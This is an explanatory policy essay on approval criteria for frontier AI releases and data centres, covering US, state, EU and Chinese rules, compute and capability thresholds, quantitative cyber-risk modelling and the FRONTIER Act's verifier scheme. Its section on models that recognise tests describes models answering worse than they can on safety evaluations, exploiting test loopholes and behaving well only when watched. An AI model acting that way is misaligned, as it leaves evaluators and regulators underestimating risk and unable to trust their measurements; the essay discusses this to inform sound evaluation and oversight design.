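# Setting approval criteria for frontier AI releases and data centres: catastrophic risk, expected benefit and the cost of delay

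## What is being approved, and who decides today

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Lawmakers usually define these models by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips, and then release them to customers. A public authority can step in when a company wants to build the data centre and when it wants to release the finished model.

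California's legislature described both the benefits and the risks of AI in a frontier AI law it passed in September 2025. The text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists possible advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, as well as the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over the models. The hard case for a regulator, a court or a company board is a release that will very probably do good but has a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

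### Approval, disclosure and liability

An approval regime bars people from starting an activity, or lets an authority stop it, unless the authority finds that the activity meets stated criteria. For example, an American company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and works.

Disclosure rules leave the decision with the company but require it to publish or file certain facts. A firm that offers shares to the public must issue a prospectus, but the securities regulator does not judge whether the shares are a good buy. When disclosure works, it works through other people. Customers may stop buying, employees may notice that a published statement is false, and prosecutors may act on the falsehood.

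Liability operates after the harm. Injured people sue, a court orders compensation, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful beforehand.

An approval regime can make two kinds of error: a false rejection, which blocks or delays something safe, and a false approval, which lets through something dangerous. Under pure disclosure or pure liability, no official can refuse a project, so false rejections arise only when a company holds itself back, and a dangerous release goes ahead whenever its developer misjudges it. Actual statutes mix approval, disclosure and liability, and their wording can mislead, so it helps to check what an official may do with a company's filing. If the official must accept any complete form, the law requires registration, whatever it calls the document.

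### Expected value and tail risk

The case for approval over liability rests largely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company has two ways to release a model, and each would bring $3 billion in benefits.

- Plan A carries a 50 per cent chance of fraud and disruption costing $2 billion. Its expected loss is 0.5 × $2 billion = $1 billion.
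- Plan B carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and otherwise does no harm. Its expected loss is 0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion.

An expected-value test approves an activity if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Both plans pass by $2 billion, but the worst case under Plan B is 500 times as bad. Plan B therefore has a tail risk, which is a very large harm with a low probability.

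Tail risks are hard to estimate from experience. If companies made a hundred independent releases like Plan B, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 90 per cent (0.999^100). If the risk were five times higher, the chance would still be about 61 per cent. So a run of safe releases is weak evidence that the risk per release is one in a thousand rather than one in two hundred.

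The other reason is that a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than $100 billion. Under Plan A it can pay for all the damage, so liability gives it good reason to avoid harm. Under Plan B its expected payout is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, which is a tenth of the expected harm. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. This is a strong argument for deciding before release, but the authority would still need a trustworthy estimate of the probability, and the one in a thousand above is invented.

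### Federal review in the United States

No federal statute requires a company to obtain permission before it releases an AI model. The White House came close to asking for something similar in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, quotes the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett describing a possible order that would have created an approval regime, with developers releasing models only after "they've been proven safe". An early draft instead gave the government 90 days to examine new models, on a voluntary basis. President Trump dropped a planned signing on 21 May after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to Politico reporting cited in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier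 AI, cybersecurity*. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

That order, number 14409, appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and sets the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model"; the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

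The 30 days run before the developer gives the model to those partners, so they come before even the limited release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advised developers to allow for this in their release schedules. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, and the order sets up no comparable process for biological weapons or loss of control. It has no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues warn that a company that does so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

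Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, interprets the clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI". It also points out that the same section orders a government test to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous line, which a mandatory regime would need first.

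The review may not be voluntary in practice. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, offline for almost three weeks. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it released the model widely only after the administration agreed. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the scheme is in effect a licence. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

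They seem right that the government has this power, but "licence" seems slightly the wrong word, because a licence comes with criteria that the applicant can read. The administration finished its framework in early August and kept it secret, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable, but objects that this one had run without published criteria or defined timelines. She argues that officials could publish the capability levels that trigger a review and keep the tests themselves classified, as export-control officials have long done with encryption and computing hardware. By autumn 2026, Washington had shown that it could stop a release, but it had not published the criteria that would make this an approval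 regime.

Other federal arrangements are voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The signatories did not back immediate legislation (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Bills before Congress in the autumn, including the FRONTIER Act, would make some of this compulsory, but none had become law as of late November (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026).

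### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have imposed binding rules on frontier AI developers, and the federal government has not. None of the three states requires a finding that a model is safe before its release. Their laws share one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the California text and the Illinois bill, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious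 crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, which follows the template, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides which capabilities are dangerous and how it assesses its safeguards before deploying a model. For each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" release. The developer may therefore publish the report at launch, and no official has to read it first.

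California requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises that no model above a certain danger level will be released without certain safeguards, breaking that promise breaks the law. California therefore has approval criteria in a sense, but the developers write them and can change them, as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The laws differ in their reporting deadlines, in their audits and in whether developers must register.

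| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Outside audit | Registration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Optional; the developer discloses how far outsiders took part | None | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional | Yes, through a state portal | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | Yes, by a filed disclosure statement | Davis Wright Tremaine |

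Registration rules could be mistaken for licensing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the signed version, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the bill gives the state emergency agency no ground for rejecting one because the model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for companies that by definition take in more than $500 million. New York's portal is similar, and a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

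Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Once a year, an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including by following its own framework. The auditor does not clear individual models, so a model could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor reviews how its developer assessed it.

Bills with stricter requirements have mostly failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the New York bill before the final texts. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this result, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. California may still go further. In November 2026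 it proposed safety standards and emergency powers for future legislation (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than any American law. Since August 2025, according to the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add smaller models to the list. Developers of these models must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and secure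 the model against theft. They don't need the Commission's approval before release, but the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but developers take part by choice.

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although this is officially a filing, in practice regulators examine the service before it opens, which makes it much more like approval than New York's portal is. But the rules apply to public services rather than to models above some level of capability, and they exclude models that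 a company uses only internally. The assessment also concentrates on prohibited content, so a model could pass and still be dangerously good at hacking.

As of December 2026, none of these governments had a binding licensing rule that made the release of a frontier model depend on a finding about catastrophic risk. A smaller country could have one in a little-noticed statute.

### Data centres

Data centre builders, by contrast, do need permission, often from several bodies, but it has nothing to do with what the computers will run. In the United States, a county or city decides whether a data centre can be built on the land. State environmental agencies issue air permits for the backup generators and often rule on water as well. The local utility and its regulators decide how much electricity the site can draw, and on what terms. Federal environmental review applies when the project needs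 federal land, money or permits.

Each of these is a full approval regime, with stated criteria and an official who can refuse. The criteria are noise, traffic, emissions, water, and the cost and reliability of power. New York's moratorium, a temporary halt on granting permits, is a similar control. Nobody designed any of them for risks from AI. A zoning board would have a weak legal case for rejecting a building because of the model its owner might train there, though it can delay the same building for years over its diesel generators.

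## Choosing which models to review and estimating their risk

Most AI models could not contribute to a catastrophe, so an authority that reviewed all of them would waste nearly all its effort. Lawmakers and companies narrow the field in stages. They use a compute threshold, which is easy to apply, to identify the largest models. They use a capability threshold to identify models with a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and require extra safeguards before those models are released. They then estimate the probability of harm.

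### Compute thresholds

Developers can measure the computation used to train a model and forecast it before training starts, which makes it a convenient trigger for a law. It is also a rough guide to danger, because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) regard it as a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend using it to decide which models to examine further, not whether a release may go ahead.

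A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, the usual American threshold. Ten thousand such chips would take a little under four months, and would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ in twelve days.

California and Illinois use a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and so do two bills in Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, counts computation from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into parts. It does not count the computation a model uses when it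 answers, although giving a model more time on a problem often improves the result.

The House bill also sorts frontier developers by size. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Every frontier developer would have to report on its new models and on safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it. Only very large developers would have to let a licensed verifier judge whether the framework is good enough.

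Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but objects to both triggers. A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything and still not count as very large. With no revenue, it would not even count as large. King proposes that meeting either test should be enough. This would not cover ordinary big companies, because the size tests apply only to a company that has trained a frontier model.

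King also objects that officials may raise the compute threshold but never lower it. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and the law would no longer cover it even though its abilities were unchanged. Officials have a reason to raise the threshold, because cheaper chips will bring many harmless models above it, but they would need to lower it to account for better methods. The restriction fits poorly with the bill's instruction to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the threshold. In Europe, by contrast, the Commission can add smaller models to its list. King would let officials raise or lower the threshold, and would also cover any model that scores high enough on dangerous-capability benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department.

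### Which harms count

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. However, it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and excludes falls in share prices from property damage. Where the state laws refer to expert-level help with a weapon, the bill refers to help that is not publicly available.

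The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many separate events. If a model helped with 10,000 separate frauds of $500,000 each, none of the $5 billion in losses would count. Koessler and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that limits on developers make most sense where one event causes large-scale harm and no other company that a court could hold responsible stands between the developer and the harm.

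The House bill also excludes information that anyone can already find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model of the kind the bill regulates. This exclusion is sound in principle, because a model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little danger. But a would-be attacker may need help more than facts, such as an explanation of why an experiment failed or a single plan drawn from forty scattered papers. Even if every fact in that plan is public, the plan itself may not be, and a court would have to decide whether the papers contain it in a substantially similar form.

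The last words of the exclusion also prevent a developer from defending a model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer, because the competitor's model is also a foundation model. The weapons clause lacks this qualification and refers only to assistance that "is not publicly available". A developer could therefore argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available and so does not count. Repeating the qualification in the weapons clause would rule out that argument.

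The definition does not specify how probable a "material" risk has to be. Elsewhere, the bill requires the largest developers' safeguards to keep a model's anticipated benefits above its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and magnitude, so someone would have to estimate a probability.

### Capability thresholds

Companies developed capability thresholds before legislators took an interest. By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy listing abilities, mostly in weapons, hacking and autonomous action, that would trigger extra safeguards. Evaluators test for these abilities with exam-style questions, practical tasks such as breaking into a test network, and trials that compare people with and without access to the model. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have the matching safeguards in place before going further.

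A model's dangerous abilities are more closely tied to harm than the computation used to train it, and they are easier to measure than the harm itself. Whether they lead to deaths also depends on how many people want to misuse them, whether those people can get access, and how well society defends itself. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies setting thresholds mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and hardly considered how likely that was. They warned that this could make the thresholds too strict.

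Thresholds can also be too lax. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. Testing abilities one at a time also misses their combined effect. A model might be mediocre at finding software flaws, good at writing deceptive emails and able to run a hundred attacks at once. It could stay below the threshold for each ability and still increase losses from cyberattacks.

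### From test results to an estimate of harm

Murray's team at the nonprofit SaferAI has published the most detailed attempt so far to turn test results into a numerical estimate of harm. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method, which the team applied to nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud to state espionage. Each risk model calculates the expected loss per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does.

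One of the nine is a ransomware attack on a firm with 75 to 250 employees, by a criminal group of about ten people who steal the firm's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment. The team first estimated the losses if the group had little or no help from AI. They broke the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking tactics, and estimated the probability that each step would work if the previous one had. They put the probability at 60 per cent for getting in, 50 per cent for running malicious code, 70 per cent for gaining administrator rights, and so on through nine uncertain steps. Multiplying these gives the attack a 6.4 per cent chance of success.

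| Factor, without AI | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attacks per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.35m | $0.8m | $1.9m |

In the table, the low chance of success is the product of the low values for all nine steps, and the high chance is the product of the high values. At the most likely values, 10 groups make 2,000 attacks a year, 128 of them succeed, and the loss is about $102 million. The loss ranges from under $30,000 a year with every factor at its low end to about $16 billion with every factor at its high end.

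The factors are unlikely to all be extreme at once, so the team uses Monte Carlo simulation to get a more sensible range. They draw a random value for each factor from its range, multiply the values, and repeat this many thousands of times to see how often each result comes up.

The inputs mix data with guesswork. The estimate of ten groups starts from roughly 700 criminal affiliates who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs, and counts only the share who work in groups of about ten, attack firms of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through unpatched software. The figure of 200 attacks a year is a compromise between three estimates: 150 from how much work ten people can do, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs to stay together. The last two assume that about one attack in ten succeeds. At the model's own success rate of 6.4 per cent, they would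 be about 550 and 625, so the baseline may be too low. A cross-check against total ransom payments is more reassuring. If all affiliates earned what these groups earn, payments would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted in 2024.

The next stage uses test results from two sets of hacking tasks. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, which has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and, for each task, asked experts to estimate every factor if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI that could solve that task and all easier ones. A new model's score determines which set of estimates the simulation uses to produce a range of yearly losses with AI. The difference from the baseline is the estimated effect of AI.

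### How reliable are the experts?

No record exists of how many extra attacks follow from a given test score, so the conditional answers are judgements. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor at each of five difficulty levels, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The ransomware model alone required 50 sets of estimates per expert. The experts then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and answered again.

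The experts agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers, where they diverged more as the tasks got harder. Experts who know they are far from the group's average should give wide ranges, so the team correlated the width of each expert's ranges with their distance from that average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some gave narrow ranges even when they were far from the group. One expert's figure for the effect of AI was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

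Expert time is scarce, so the team had human experts estimate only the ransomware risk model. For the other eight, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from 2025, play five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human panel's estimates of the increase in total losses were much larger, in some places by more than a factor of ten.

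Using the simulated experts, the team found that AI as capable as the best of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowers the average. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI left those attackers worse off.

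In the ransomware model with AI, 90 per cent of the simulated outcomes fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a range of about 200-fold. The human experts' distribution was more skewed, with a mean above the 75th percentile. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, which seems right. The models are more useful for finding which factor most affects the result and where experts disagree.

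The estimates also leave out things that would matter to a regulator. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers get round every safeguard and that defenders do not respond, which pushes the estimate up. They do not model entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes it down. They also ask for averages, although the damage from cyberattacks probably includes rare, enormous losses that people find hard to judge. They suggest that decision-makers might prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. The statutory definition requires exactly that, and the chance of a single loss above $1 billion can hardly be inferred from 128 separate losses of $0.8 million.

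### An example with a catastrophe in it

The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophe. Plan B, the imaginary release with $3 billion in benefits, carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Suppose the disaster is a biological attack within a year of release. The figures below are invented, but they show what an estimator would have to believe to reach that probability.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
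|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that want to carry out an attack | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Success added by the model, in percentage points | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

Without the model, 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed. With it, the central estimate is 0.2 per cent, an increase of 0.1 percentage points. Five groups each making 0.2 attempts a year make one attempt a year in total, so the release adds 1 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, to the yearly chance of catastrophe.

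Setting every factor to the low end of its range gives 1 in 100,000, and setting every factor to the high end gives 1 in 10. The 90 per cent range for the result is roughly 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 55 if each factor's range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the factors vary independently, and each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given multiple as too low by the same multiple.

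The average of that distribution is about 1 in 210, nearly five times the central estimate, because a few very bad possibilities pull it up, as they did with the human experts' ransomware figures. An expected-value calculation should use the average, which raises the expected harm from $1 billion to about $4.7 billion. With $3 billion in benefits, the release would pass using the central estimate but fail using the average, so a regulator needs to know which one the developer has reported.

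The success figures would be the hardest to obtain. Evaluators can randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare their results, but they cannot reasonably ask volunteers to make a pathogen. They have to use harmless laboratory tasks and then judge how well success at those predicts success in an attack. These trials are also expensive and can test only existing models.

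### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk, the risk a release adds, depends on the baseline. Suppose that in the biological example, attackers using models already on sale succeed 0.18 per cent of the time. Compared with a world without AI, the new model raises the success rate by 0.1 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, but compared with existing models, it raises them by only 0.02 points and 1 in 5,000. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, the company could claim that its own release adds no risk.

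Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if every company counts its competitors' expected releases in the baseline, each can justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless. They left open whether the baseline should include current AI systems at all and, if so, whether a company may count its own.

Some researchers leave current AI systems out of the baseline. Murray and colleagues compare attackers who all use AI with attackers who get little or no help from it. Their figure therefore measures the effect of AI in general. A regulator judging one release would need to run the risk model with and without that release and take the difference. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) similarly defines marginal risk as the risk AI adds beyond traditional attack methods.

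A rule that instead compares each release with existing models can let the total risk creep up, because many small steps can each pass. Suppose such a rule allows any release that adds less than 1 in 2,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe. Ten models come out, each adding 0.04 percentage points to the success rate of biological attacks. At one attempt a year, each model adds 1 in 2,500 to the yearly chance of catastrophe, so all ten pass. By the end, the success rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. A limit on the total increase since the starting point would have stopped the second model.

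There is still a good case for comparing a release with existing models, because if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking the new model gives up its benefits and prevents almost no harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download. It treats the added risk as minimal when a model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but notes that most current evaluations don't make this comparison.

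*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from researchers at Berkeley, treats comparison with existing models as most dangerous for open-weight releases. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If each open release were judged only against the previous one, the baseline would rise permanently every time, which the researchers call a "slippery slope". The open-weight framework has a milder version of this problem. It applies lighter rules to models well below the best closed models, so as closed models improve, those rules will cover models that are more and more dangerous in absolute terms.

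A regulator could ask for estimates of both the risk a release adds to what is already available and the total risk AI has added since a fixed date. It could use the first to judge whether refusing the release would achieve anything, and the second to judge whether successive releases have together added too much risk. This would be awkward once the total reached its limit, because the next applicant would be refused over risk that earlier companies had mostly created.

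The regulator should also ask for both figures in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that doubles the chance that an attack succeeds may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many people attempt one.

### Models that recognise tests

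All of these estimates start from measurements of a model's abilities, which are getting harder to make. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Suppose the biological model recognises a safety test and answers worse than it could. Evaluators conclude that it adds 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's success when it really adds 0.3. The true chance of catastrophe is then 3 in 1,000, three times the estimate. Consulting more experts would not help, because they would all be estimating the risk given the wrong score. The simulated range would not widen either, because it reflects disagreement among the experts, not errors in the score they share. A model can also score too high if it exploits a loophole in the test that would not exist in a real attack.

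Evaluators can partly deal with hidden skills by retraining a copy of the model to do its best on dangerous tasks. The problem is worse for loss of control, where evaluators want to know what the model would choose to do. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it would pass, and evaluators would learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. This seems a strong reason to treat a low score as a lower bound on the risk and to set capability thresholds with a safety margin.

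The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a model that used deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The duty would not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it. A model that hid an ability in an ordinary test might therefore trigger a report, but only if the developer noticed.

### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

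Koessler and colleagues recommend using these uncertain risk estimates to set capability thresholds in advance, rather than relying on capability thresholds alone. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, the most risk it will accept. It then builds risk models that trace how a capability could lead to harm, and uses them to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators check whether a model has reached it when the model is ready for release.

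In the biological example, suppose the limit is an added 1-in-2,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If there is one attempt a year, a model may add no more than 0.05 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. Experts pick the test score at which they expect a model to add that much, and a model that scores higher needs safeguards. If a model would add 0.1 points, its safeguards must stop at least half the attackers from using it.

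One argument for using a risk threshold is consistency. A company that sets thresholds by intuition may tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing, whereas a common unit such as expected deaths makes the two comparable. A risk threshold also sets the acceptable level of risk before a company has a finished product and a reason to find its risk acceptable. Because the regulator does not prescribe particular safeguards, companies are also free to find cheaper ways of meeting the limit.

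The main argument against risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are poor, which the ransomware study supports. Companies also have a reason to make their estimates low. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge the acquisition, production and release of a pathogen, so that nobody controls the total. Using risk thresholds also requires somebody to decide how much a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions implicitly every time they release a model. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them, and that release decisions should rest mainly on measured capabilities until the estimates improve.

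Their advice has held up fairly well. Converting a risk limit into a test score does not remove the uncertainty, since the same score would mean a risk of 1 in 400 if there were five attempts a year instead of one. But it lets outsiders examine the assumptions at a time when doing so won't hold up a release. The estimator can also revise the score when new evidence arrives, for example on how many groups are trying.

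In 2024, Koessler and her co-authors wrote that regulators had yet to use capability thresholds. Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA now decides when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model", but officials keep the level secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it corresponds to any particular risk. Researchers have also put numbers on risks previously described only in words, and their estimates have confirmed that the uncertainty is wide.

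The FRONTIER Act would go further than existing American law. A large developer's framework would have to explain how the developer identifies the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, and how it uses an outside party to assess the risk of exceeding them. The bill calls these "risk thresholds", though its description would also fit capability thresholds with no probability attached. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. But under the House bill developers would still choose the thresholds, and a licensed verifier would judge whether the result was adequate for the largest developers.

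## Weighing expected benefits against expected harm

The FRONTIER Act would have outside verifiers judge whether the largest AI developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text applies an expected-value test, under which mitigation is acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

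A regulator that looked only at risk would treat a model that speeds up cancer research the same as an equally dangerous one that writes advertising slogans. Fischhoff argues in *Acceptable Risk* that a logically defensible rule has to consider a technology's benefits as well as its risks. Avin's *AI Regulation*, a flow chart of how a government could license advanced models, puts the question "Model benefits outweigh risks?" just before release. Experts would first attack the model, and members of the public would see demonstrations and give their views. Development would stop if the answer to the question was no.

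### Who would apply the test

Under the House bill, a negative answer would not stop anything by itself. Private firms called independent verification organisations would apply the test, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes as the benchmark for their assessments. To get a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, each firm would submit a plan with its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. Two firms could therefore put different values on a life and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Under Secretary would have the power to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could prevent this.

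The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If it found a weakness, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. The fines in this part of the bill are for procedural failures, such as not hiring a verifier or withholding records. They do not apply merely because a model's risks outweigh its benefits.

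Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found a similar gap in the discussion draft that preceded the bill. A developer who followed the procedures might not have had to do anything meaningful about an auditor's recommendations. The introduced bill leaves this to regulators, who must write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action". It is stricter about imminent catastrophic risks. A verifier must refer them to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

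The developer would also choose its own verifier. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a July 2026 commentary on the draft, warns that people with a conflict of interest find it extremely difficult to weigh costs and benefits. It quotes the AI model Fable's summary: "The auditor certifies a balancing test, and the developer holds the scale". Developers also pay their auditors under Illinois's audit law, and Bullock expects a race to the bottom there as auditors compete to cause the least trouble. He thinks federal licensing could prevent this.

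King argues that competition will reward good verifiers, since no developer wants one that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a thorough verifier may well be slow and expensive. He also points out that a verifier could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail the benefit test, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

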